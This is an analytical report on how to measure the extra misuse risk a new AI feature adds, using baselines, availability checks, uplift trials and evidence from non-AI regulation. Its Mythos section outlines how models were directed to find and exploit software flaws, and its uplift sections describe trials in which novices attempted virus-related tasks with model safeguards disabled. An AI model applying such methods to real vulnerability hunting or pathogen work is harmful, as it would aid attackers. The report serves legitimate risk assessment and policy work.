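New metros, tramways and secondary railways in France are also judged by comparison, but the law restricts what can serve as the reference. It uses a version of the GAMAB principle called GAME, for "globally at least equivalent". A guide from STRMTG, the state agency responsible for the safety of these systems, traces GAME to a 2003 decree. STRMTG sets out the current rules in *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022).

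A reference system must have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The three old hips would have failed this requirement. Even exact equivalence to an unsafe system does not count. The applicant must also identify every difference between current good practice and the practice the reference system followed, and either remove or justify each one. The baseline therefore moves with time, as a post-AI baseline does, but towards greater safety.

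An applicant may use different references for different parts of a system, but must also examine how the parts work together, because proving each part safe does not prove that the whole is safe. This rule addresses the weakness of the split predicate. It is just as relevant to an AI feature that combines an existing image model, social network and reply function, each of which has caused little trouble on its own.

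STRMTG also limits what can offset a danger. A better record on individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, cannot make up for a greater risk of collective ones, such as derailments. The applicant also may not count the safety benefit of travellers switching from more dangerous road transport, because the agency believes that this would inevitably reduce the safety of future systems. This second restriction could rule out a tram that is slightly less safe than other trams but would still save lives because enough of its passengers would otherwise have driven.

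The photo app's company faces the same issue when it says that its button draws people away from a program with no safeguards. That benefit is easy to exaggerate, and a company that relies on it can justify almost any safeguard that is better than none. Reviewers can show how much the benefit affects the result by reporting the result with and without it.

The French system cannot be copied directly. Few AI products stay unchanged for two years, so hardly any could serve as a reference, and some features have no real predecessor. When an innovation has no reference system, STRMTG expects an explicit risk analysis instead of a comparison, and the same would be sensible for AI.

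### Two baselines in every report

The case for a post-AI baseline remains strong, because it describes the world in which the company decides. Refusing the button will prevent 1,000 fakes a year, so a reviewer who blames it for all 5,000 added since 2023 overstates the benefit of refusal fivefold and could block a useful feature for little gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard may hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A pre-AI baseline also becomes harder to test, because researchers who want to know what people could do with the tools of 2023 have to keep participants away from AI, which is now built into ordinary software.

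The Forum also acknowledges the main weakness of a moving baseline, which is that one irresponsible release shifts it for everyone. The company therefore needs the current baseline to judge its own launch and a fixed one to see where a series of launches is leading.

A workable rule is to report at least two baselines, one of them fixed in time. The current baseline should normally be the same product without the feature, alongside only the tools already available. The fixed baseline should be a calendar date that the company chooses before it sees the results, preferably one when the harm was at a tolerable level. For each baseline, the company should list the tools included, note whether its own earlier products are among them, and give the increase in risk over that baseline in absolute numbers.

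The company should also decide in advance how large an increase in risk it will accept against each baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to distinguish minimal from substantial increases by comparing them with appropriate base cases. A company that chooses the base case after seeing the results can make almost any increase look minimal.

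For the button, the report would give an expected total of 11,000 fakes a year, compared with 10,000 for the same app without the button and 6,000 for the whole country in 2023. It would also state that the button accounts for 1,000 of the 5,000 fakes added since 2023. The company has an argument for launching if it considers 1,000 acceptable, and the regulator has a reason to look at the other 4,000. If the company later wants to use a more recent fixed date, it should keep publishing the comparison with 2023 as well.

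## Checking that the capability is available elsewhere

A baseline built from "the tools already available" depends on what those tools can do and for whom. The claim that "people can already do this" may be wrong about the people, the tool or the result, but reviewers can test it once they have filled in those details. For the photo app, the full claim might be that a 14-year-old with an ordinary laptop can use a particular free program to make an equally convincing fake of a classmate within an hour. A few volunteers could check that in an afternoon.

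### How export officials test the claim

American export law has a formal test for the same argument. An exporter who cannot get a licence for sensitive equipment may object that the buyer can get it from another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the federal export regulations, sets out when this objection succeeds. The item must be "available-in-fact" to the country concerned, come from a non-American source, be of comparable quality, and exist in sufficient quantity to make the American control "ineffective in achieving its purpose".

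The definitions rule out some weak versions of the argument. For countries not on the list of controlled destinations, an item ordinarily does not count as available if its foreign suppliers can sell it only under a comparable export licence. By the same logic, a rival AI model that refuses the same requests is not an alternative. Comparable quality covers function, technological approach, performance, maintainability, service life and any other attribute relevant to the reason for the control. If the worry about the photo app is humiliation in front of classmates, where the picture appears is one of those attributes, even though a laboratory comparing image quality would ignore it.

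The exporter has to supply evidence, such as sales receipts, shipping documents, eyewitness reports of the item in use, samples, or comparisons by independent laboratories. The bureau usually needs several kinds of evidence for each criterion. An advertisement counts but is rarely enough alone. Many companies that say "other tools already do this" offer evidence no stronger than an advertisement.

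An exporter cannot defeat a control through a series of small sales that add up to a sufficient quantity. Even if a claim that the item is available abroad succeeds, the President may keep the control for six months, and for up to twelve more if negotiations are progressing. During that time, the government must negotiate with the supplying country to stop the supply. If the negotiations fail, the bureau lifts the control. AI companies seldom consider trying to get the alternative removed. A company that finds a dangerous rival tool could report it to the app stores as well as cite it in a launch review.

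The test has limits as a model for AI. The regulations apply only to national-security controls, and they exempt certain encryption products from mandatory availability reviews. They are also dated, and list Estonia and Latvia among the controlled countries. More importantly, the test is about what a country can obtain, and governments have engineers and purchasing departments. Officials therefore have little reason to ask whether the buyer has heard of the product or can make it work, but those may be the most important questions when the user is a teenager.

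### A checklist for the alternative

For a consumer feature, reviewers should examine the following eight properties.

| Property | What to find out | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of result | Whether the alternative produces the result that does the harm, not merely something similar | Comparison by judges who do not know which tool made which result |
| Price | The full cost, including equipment, subscriptions and failed attempts | Current prices and records from trials |
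| Skill and equipment | Whether the people of concern can make it work with what they own | Trials with people of similar age and ability |
| Reliability | How many attempts a usable result takes, and how often the tool refuses | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks |
| Speed | Time from having the idea to having the result, including installation | Timed trials by people who have never used the tool |
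| Supply | How many people can use it, how often, and whether it is still online | Usage limits and a fresh download |
| Risk of detection | Who can see the misuse and trace it to a person | Logging, reporting and account rules |
| Awareness | Whether the people of concern know of the tool or would quickly find it | Surveys, search data and forum posts |

Reviewers can run most of these trials with harmless edits to pictures of consenting adults. They should not be the participants, because people who build AI products are much better than the average pupil at installing software, and their success would show only that the alternative is available to experts.

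A single alternative has to be comparable to the new feature on every property that matters. A company might cite a professional editing program for quality, a free one for price and a rival app for ease of use, even though no single product offers all three. This is the same problem as the hip implant's split predicate.

The same person must also have all of these properties. Suppose 80 percent of the pupils who might misuse the button know about the free program, 50 percent own a powerful enough computer, and 40 percent could install it. If the three are independent of one another, only 16 percent of these pupils meet all three conditions (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4), even though each figure alone may seem high enough to support the company's claim. The share could be as high as 40 percent if the same technically minded pupils account for all three figures, or zero if the groups overlap as little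 as possible. Separate surveys wouldn't narrow this range, so reviewers need to ask each pupil about all three.

Which properties matter depends on who might misuse the capability. A $30 subscription or a two-hour installation might deter a bored 14-year-old, while supply and the risk of detection may matter most to a criminal gang. Because an alternative can be within reach of one group in the threat description but not another, reviewers should record a separate finding for each group.

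### Whether misuse would stay the same

Adding a feature may change the total amount of misuse even if the alternative passes every check. Williams and colleagues examined this problem for AI companies that might lower their safeguards because a competitor's are weaker. They identify three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

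First, bad actors must know about the competitor's risky model. Williams and colleagues call this "questionable" because information about a model's dangerous capabilities may not be public. A famous company can therefore add to misuse by relaxing its safeguards.

Bad actors must also be able to switch easily. The verdict is again "questionable", although Williams and colleagues think switching is probably easy in most cases. The main exception is moving from a closed model to an open one, which may require computing equipment and some technical work. A pupil who had to replace a button in a phone app with a program on a computer would be in roughly this position.

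The third condition is that using both models together brings no additional benefit. Williams and colleagues judge this "unlikely" to hold, since models often have complementary strengths. With the photo app, for example, a pupil might use the free program to make one convincing fake, then use the button to produce twenty variations and post them under the original photograph. Neither tool alone would have done as much damage, so the button adds harm even for a pupil who already has the program.

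These verdicts are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and cover only deliberate misuse, but they show what a company has to establish. Reviewers can use the checklist to determine awareness and much of the difficulty of switching. To test for combined use, they should give one group the existing tool and another group both tools, then compare the results. Comparing each tool alone would miss the effect of using them together.

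A competitor's tool is hard to assess because, as Williams and colleagues point out, its published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and outsiders cannot see all its safeguards. For example, a reviewer who gets a rival app to produce a humiliating fake might conclude that the app has no protections, unaware that the rival suspends such accounts the next day. Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Reviewers should therefore treat an unverified rival tool as an uncertain alternative and report their estimate of marginal risk with and without it.

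### Why California does not count other AI models

A more recent legal test doesn't count most AI tools as alternatives. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the most powerful models to address "catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition leaves out risk from information that a model outputs if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" and "from a source other than a foundation model".

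Those last words prevent a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because another company's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answer. The developer can still point to a textbook or a website, but not to another general-purpose AI model. The New York and Illinois laws define a foundation model as any AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. They set no minimum size, so even a small open-weight model counts, whereas a "frontier model" must have been trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

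A summary can easily omit these words. A floor analysis from the California Legislature lists the exemption among the bill's amendments and describes it as covering information in substantially the same form as "a publicly available source". Under that description, a public chatbot might count as such a source.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have the same clause, word for word, in their definitions of catastrophic risk. Illinois was the third state to adopt what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the same core template.

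Counting a risk that turns out to be small adds only a modest burden under these laws, which mainly require large developers to assess catastrophic risks, explain how they manage them and report incidents. One objection, which would be serious against a ban, is that the clause ignores what is already available in 2026. If a free chatbot already gives an answer to anyone who asks, a second chatbot that gives the same answer may add very little risk.

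The clause is also ambiguous. A hundred scattered research papers may contain the same facts as one tailored set of instructions, but probably not in a "substantially similar form". It is unclear how the clause applies when someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website. The exclusion covers information, so it does not obviously help a developer whose model carries out a cyberattack itself.

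These laws don't cover the photo app, but its reviewers could use the same distinction, reporting separately what a pupil can do with conventional editing software and what only other AI tools make possible. If nearly all the existing fakes come from AI tools, the company's claim is about what its competitors have done, and the fixed 2023 baseline matters more.

### Could small models match Claude Mythos Preview?

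Whether a capability is available elsewhere depends heavily on the exact task, as a dispute from April 2026 shows. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected partners and open-source developers. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws and building exploits (working attacks that use those flaws). Restricting it made little sense if people could already do the same with small, freely available models.

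*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had the model look for security flaws. Anthropic gave it a whole software project and a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test its own suspicions. To spread the search, Anthropic had it rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws and assigned different files to different copies of the model. The flaws it found included one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in another operating system, OpenBSD.

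Within two days, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, published a challenge titled *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He gave eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, the faulty sections of code that Anthropic had already identified. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw. One, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another worked out part of it. The models received background information and often hints. The OpenBSD prompt, for example, pointed to the kind of arithmetic that caused the flaw.

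Fort acknowledged these limits, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He did not claim that they could find the flaws and build attacks from start to finish. He argued that a good surrounding system can narrow the search before a model sees the code, so much of the work does not need an exceptional model. Other people often left out the need for such a system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a penetration tester (a professional who looks for security weaknesses), found that public discussion often went well beyond what Fort had claimed.

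A model that succeeds on a section of code someone has already singled out may still fail on a whole system, mainly because of false alarms. Suppose a project has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags half of the sound sections will produce about 5,000 alarms, only one of them useful. It would still get a perfect score if tested on the faulty section alone. Fort's own follow-up suggests that this problem is real. After a reader's challenge, he showed several of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b judged it safe every time, and three models reported a flaw in every run.

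Such a test also leaves out most of the cost of searching, because it starts with the right section of code. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, which produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but they note that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the difference. Semgrep, which also sells security software, gave the entire file containing each flaw to three leading closed models and two that it classed as open-source, with a simple request to find the flaw. None fully identified either flaw in eight runs each, though a few runs came close. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, the results improved sharply, and all three closed models recognised the nature of the FreeBSD flaw in every run. Even the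 whole-file test was easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because Semgrep had already chosen the right file.

This is good evidence that narrowing the search matters, but eight runs cannot show that a model will never succeed. A model with a 1 percent chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would fail all eight about 92 percent of the time (0.99⁸). Semgrep acknowledges that someone could run a cheap model many more times and still save money.

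Fort then tried a search without hand-picked code. *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that ran the complete cores of both operating systems through inexpensive models and detected the FreeBSD flaw. However, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* points out that this rerun used gpt-5.4-nano, a closed OpenAI model. When clearbluejar tested the scanner on about 50 files, two open-weight models at first seemed to miss the flaw, but a second run cast doubt on that. The penetration tester's review adds that Fort's follow-up did not claim to rediscover the harder OpenBSD flaw. By mid-April, there was fair evidence that a cheap model inside a suitable system could find the easier flaw, but not that small open models could match Mythos in general.

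The comparison also left out Anthropic's main concern, which Cheng, Lucas and colleagues say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Fort asked his models to reason about how an attack might work, but not to build one. Vidoc Security used two leading closed models in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), and likewise found the building blocks widely accessible but considered using them reliably the hard part.

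Both companies had something to gain, since Anthropic benefits if its model looks exceptional and AISLE sells a system that uses other companies' models to find software flaws. AISLE's system does appear to be a strong alternative. In June, AISLE credited itself and Anthropic with finding three publicly recorded FreeBSD flaws each in the same release cycle. But that system is available to AISLE and its customers, and it includes a year of specialist engineering that a would-be attacker would not get by downloading a small model.

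The answer has also changed with time. In August, APNIC published *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), in which a researcher reported replicating the findings and discovering new flaws with older commercial models and an open-weight one, GLM 5.1. The researcher had built a specialised workflow that kept a record of the search and passed tasks between several AI agents, so skill still mattered. But a reviewer who had rejected the availability claim in April would have needed to reconsider it by August, at least for finding flaws. Export officials can also reopen an earlier decision when new evidence affects it. A company should therefore record the date of its availability finding, the exact versions tested and the task they performed, and repeat the test before relying on the finding for another launch.

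## Measuring what convenience adds

People may not use an alternative even if it is good, cheap and well known. A pupil may be able to install the free program that makes humiliating fakes but never bother. Reviewers therefore need to know how many people would do something harmful only because a feature made it easy. In the earlier illustration, 1,000 of the 4,000 fakes made each year with the photo app's button came from new misusers, but that 25 percent was an assumption. A real company would have to estimate the percentage, and the estimate could reverse its launch decision.

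### Determined people and passing impulses

Some people expect the percentage to be close to zero because they assume that anyone who wants to cause harm chooses the aim first and the tool afterwards. If one tool becomes harder to get, that person switches to another, and a convenient new tool changes only which tool they use.

Others think much harm is opportunistic. People act on a passing impulse with whatever is at hand, and even a small obstacle gives the impulse time to fade. If this is true of most misusers, almost none of the 4,000 fakes would have been made without the feature.

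Each account fits some people, so we need to know how many people each one fits. The best evidence comes from outside AI, where governments and police have made harmful acts slightly harder and researchers have measured the effects.

### Smaller packs of a common painkiller

In September 1998 the British government limited the number of tablets in a pack of the painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen) to reduce deaths and liver damage from overdoses. Earlier interviews with hospital patients had suggested that many overdoses were impulsive and involved medicine already in the home. The drug stayed on open sale, so the limit made it only slightly harder to get and should have had almost no effect if most people who overdosed were determined to do so.

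Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, followed the law's results in England and Wales for 11 years. Using interrupted time-series analysis, they fitted a trend to quarterly deaths from 1993 until the law took effect, extended it to 2009 to estimate what would have happened without the law, and compared it with the actual deaths. Deaths that coroners recorded as suicide or of undetermined intent averaged 17 a quarter below the trend (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 25), or 765 fewer deaths over the whole period, a reduction of 43 percent. On the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have kept rising without the law, the reduction was 36 percent.

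The weak point is the estimate of what would have happened without the law. Deaths from other drugs also fell, by 25 percent, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths in late 1998. Adjusting for them barely changed the result. However, if the analysis starts from January 1998, when manufacturers began to change the packs, the sudden drop disappears and only a downward trend remains. Morgan and colleagues (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, compared paracetamol with other drugs over a shorter period and were more sceptical. They saw average deaths fall from 212 to 154 a year but found little evidence that the law was the cause, according to Buckley and Gunnell (2007) in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* Studies in Scotland also found no effect on deaths. The law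 probably saved lives in England and Wales, but the number is less certain than the confidence interval implies.

There was some displacement. *UK legislation on analgesic packs*, an earlier evaluation, found that overdoses of a different painkiller increased after the law, with little or no effect on deaths. Gunnell and colleagues could not estimate how many people switched to other methods. Suicides by all methods fell during the period, so there is no sign that switching cancelled the benefit, but suicide rates were also falling for other reasons.

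It is less clear that the number of attempts fell. One Oxford hospital treated an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year before the law and 602 a year afterwards. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports that hospital admissions fell by 11 to 31 percent in five of six studies, although it rates most of the reviews on medicines as critically low in quality. The findings may be compatible, because the Oxford figure also includes people who came to the hospital but didn't need a bed. According to *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England*, these overdoses still lead to an estimated 50,000 hospital visits a year.

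Friction can therefore make each attempt less harmful without making attempts much rarer. A daily limit on the photo app's button might stop any pupil from making twenty fakes without changing how many pupils make one. Reviewers who count only misusers would miss that benefit, and they would also miss the harm if a feature helped existing misusers do more.

### Crime does not simply move around the corner

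Criminologists have studied displacement, the movement of crime to another place, time, target or method, for decades because critics raise it as an objection to almost every lock, camera and street light. Such measures, which make a crime harder to commit without trying to change the offender, are known as situational crime prevention. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009, *Criminology*) reviewed 102 evaluations of these measures, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had been displaced. They found displacement in 26 percent of the observations and the reverse, called diffusion of benefit, in which crime also fell where nobody had intervened, in 27 percent. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the amounts, the displaced crime was on average smaller than the reduction.

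The 26 percent figure is the share of observations in which some displacement appeared, not the share of offenders who switched, and it does not show how much crime moved in each case. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which holds the evaluations, explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, and it advises readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. About half of the more than 200 available evaluations did not allow a check for displacement. Evaluators may also have missed some displacement, since a burglar who turns to online fraud will not appear in the figures for the next street.

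Later reviews tried to measure how much crime moves elsewhere, and they qualified the finding more than they corrected it. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, combined the results of police operations in particular places. They found no significant overall change in crime nearby, with a slight tendency for nearby areas to benefit too. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades such reviews, has low confidence in this one. Displacement also seems uncommon when police act across larger areas.

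These percentages cannot be applied directly in a launch review. Displacement may be more complete online, because finding another app takes only a search, whereas a burglar has to get to know a new street. But making a fake of a classmate takes far less resolve than burglary, and casual acts are probably more sensitive to convenience. The studies also describe what happened when something became harder, while a launch makes something easier. The evidence does justify scepticism towards a company that assumes, without data, that every misuser would have found another tool, and towards a critic who assumes that none would.

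### How an uplift trial works

AI researchers have put most of their effort into a different measurement, uplift. In an uplift trial, researchers recruit volunteers whose skills resemble those of the people they are worried about, and assign them at random to two groups, so that the groups differ only by chance in talent, experience and determination. One group gets the AI system as well as ordinary tools, while the control group gets only the ordinary tools. Everyone attempts the same task, and assessors score the results against fixed criteria without knowing which group produced them. The estimated uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

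The control group's tools are the baseline. The baseline is pre-AI if the group has only a search engine and post-AI if it has a rival's model.

### Novices in the laboratory

The strongest biology trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which ran in a working laboratory in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks without instruction. Together, the tasks resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other group also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

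Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate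 steps tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not have a very large effect, but it does not settle whether they had a modest one.

AI made a much clearer difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with up to 13 hours to solve them. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent with the internet alone to just over 17 percent with AI. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio; accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. Assignment to the two conditions was also less rigorous,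 because ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. The models working alone often beat the novices who used them, so on some tasks the novices may have made the models' results worse.

The contrast between the two trials is plausible. A model can fully answer a written question but cannot do the physical work of an experiment, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fit this contrast less well. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, and that novices in the institute's internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

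### Other trials, and how quickly they age

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people of varying skill, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Most of the estimated effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technically trained participants. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks.

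By June 2026 that result was out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, concluded that the AI agents available in April had made such attacks possible for far more people, including those without special expertise. An agent carries out the work itself, so a novice's ability to use advice matters less. Laboratory trials also go out of date. A senior author of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that four leading models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up.

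Companies that want an answer before a launch tend to run smaller trials. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one that compared the company's new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. Both are open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Because the control group used Kimi K3, the trial has a post-AI baseline, which suits a decision about whether to release Beam.

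The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, a difference in Beam's favour that comes mostly from one person, who earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The scores point that way, but ten people per group are too few to establish it. One Beam user in ten scored above zero, which is consistent with a true proportion anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

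Some problems remain even with larger samples. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests, warns that members of a control group may use AI at home after hours and that incentives can greatly affect how well participants perform. In the laboratory trial, four people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI.

### What a trial cannot count

Everyone in an uplift trial has agreed to attempt the task, usually for pay. The laboratory volunteers received an hourly wage and a bonus for finishing, and they attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. Many people acting on their own would have given up in the first week, and most would never have started. By recruiting and paying people, researchers remove the differences in motivation that convenience might affect.

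The number of successful misuses is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose people in the photo app's country attempt 20,000 fakes a year and half succeed, which gives the original 10,000. The button could bring the total to 11,000 by raising attempts to 22,000 or by raising the share that succeed to 55%.

| | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Fakes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
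| No button | 20,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Button makes fakes easier to finish | 20,000 | 55% | 11,000 |
| Button tempts more people to try | 22,000 | 50% | 11,000 |

A large enough uplift trial would detect the rise from 50 to 55 percent but not the rise in attempts, so a null result cannot support the claim that a consumer feature adds no risk.

Some trials contain hints about motivation. In the laboratory trial, more people in the AI group started the tasks. In the cybersecurity trial, AI helped novices most with the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think part of this early help may have been motivation to continue. But these people had already signed up, so these results about persistence don't show who would begin in the first place.

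Forecasters also treat success in a trial as only part of the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and experienced forecasters to imagine a future laboratory trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they evidently did not expect the danger to grow in proportion to novices' skill. These estimates are opinions, and most of the same people had overestimated how much AI would help in the real trial.

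Companies have some records of attempted misuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such a count includes only the misusers one company caught, and it cannot show which of them would otherwise have used another tool and which would have done nothing.

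### Measuring attempts

A staggered launch comes closest to directly measuring what the button adds. The photo app's company could release it in a randomly chosen half of the country's regions and withhold it from the rest for six months. If each half starts with 5,000 fakes a year, and the yearly rate rises to 5,600 with the button and 5,100 without it, the button accounts for 500 extra fakes a year, or 1,000 once the whole country has it. The company must count fakes made with any tool, for example through schools and victims' helplines. If it counted only those made with its own button, it would find about 2,000 in the launch regions but could not tell how many would have been made anyway with other tools.

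This design works poorly when harm is rare or crosses borders. Two regions that each expect 100 reports will often differ by as many as 28 through chance alone, which would hide a 10 percent increase. Pupils in one region can make fakes of people in another, and news of the button may lead people in the other region to look for similar tools. Both effects would make the button seem less harmful than it is. The method also requires real victims, which may be defensible for a mild harm that the company can stop quickly, but not for a biological attack.

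A change in price or access after launch can provide similar evidence, much as the limit on pack sizes did. Suppose the company starts to require a verified account, and fakes made with the button fall from 4,000 to 1,600 a year while the country's total falls from 11,000 to 10,400. Of the 2,400 fakes that disappeared from the app, 1,800 must have been made elsewhere instead, which is a displacement rate of 75 percent. But companies often tighten access after a scandal, when publicity, new filters and police attention may also reduce misuse. Removing convenience also doesn't exactly reverse the effect of adding it, because someone who learned through the button that they liked making fakes may then install a program they would never have looked for before.

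Surveys are the only one of these methods a company can use before anyone has the feature. Researchers could tell half the respondents about a one-tap button and the other half about a program they would have to install, then ask whether they would use it on a picture of someone they know. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but many people will not admit that they would, and others will misjudge what they would do when angry or showing off to friends.

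A list experiment partly overcomes the embarrassment. One group says how many of four harmless activities they would consider, and another group gets the same list with the harmful one added. Nobody reveals which activities they chose, and the difference between the groups' average answers estimates the share who would consider the harmful one. This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, and answers that typically vary by about one item, the margin of error is roughly nine percentage points either way, so a survey of that size could easily fail to detect that a feature tempted one pupil in twenty.

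## Measuring what scale and default settings add: Grok's image editing on X

A survey of possible misusers will miss some of the harm a feature does, because many of the people who cause that harm never went looking for the feature. This incidental harm grows with the number of users, even if the feature gives nobody a new capability.

### Accidents and audiences

Suppose one edit in a million turns an ordinary photograph into a humiliating one that nobody asked for. The free program has 20,000 users who each edit 50 pictures a year, so its one million edits cause about one accident a year. The photo app uses the same model and has 20 million equally active users, so it causes about 1,000. Nearly all of these are marginal, since few of the app's users would otherwise have installed the program. Testing would probably not have revealed the problem, because a trial of 10,000 edits has a 99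 percent chance of producing no accidents.

Public display multiplies the harm again. If 1,000 pictures appear in public replies and 200 people see each one, there are 200,000 viewings, mostly by people who did not ask to see them. If the number of users then doubles, and both the number of pictures and the audience for each picture double with it, there are four times as many viewings.

### What research on defaults supports

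A default setting applies to everyone who makes no choice. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each compared an opt-out default, which applies unless people decline it, with an opt-in one. Opt-out defaults raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points on average.

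The results varied widely. Forty-six were significantly positive, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. About 98 percent of the variation could not be explained by chance. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. They also worked better in consumer decisions than in environmental ones.

An average like this is too high if researchers tend to publish only their successes. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they warned that such checks are unreliable when results vary so much. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) covers a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. Correcting for publication bias cut the average effect from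 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the effect fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 using only the most precise result from each study. Maier and colleagues called the evidence for that group undecided, since the ranges around both corrected estimates ran from zero to more than 0.4.

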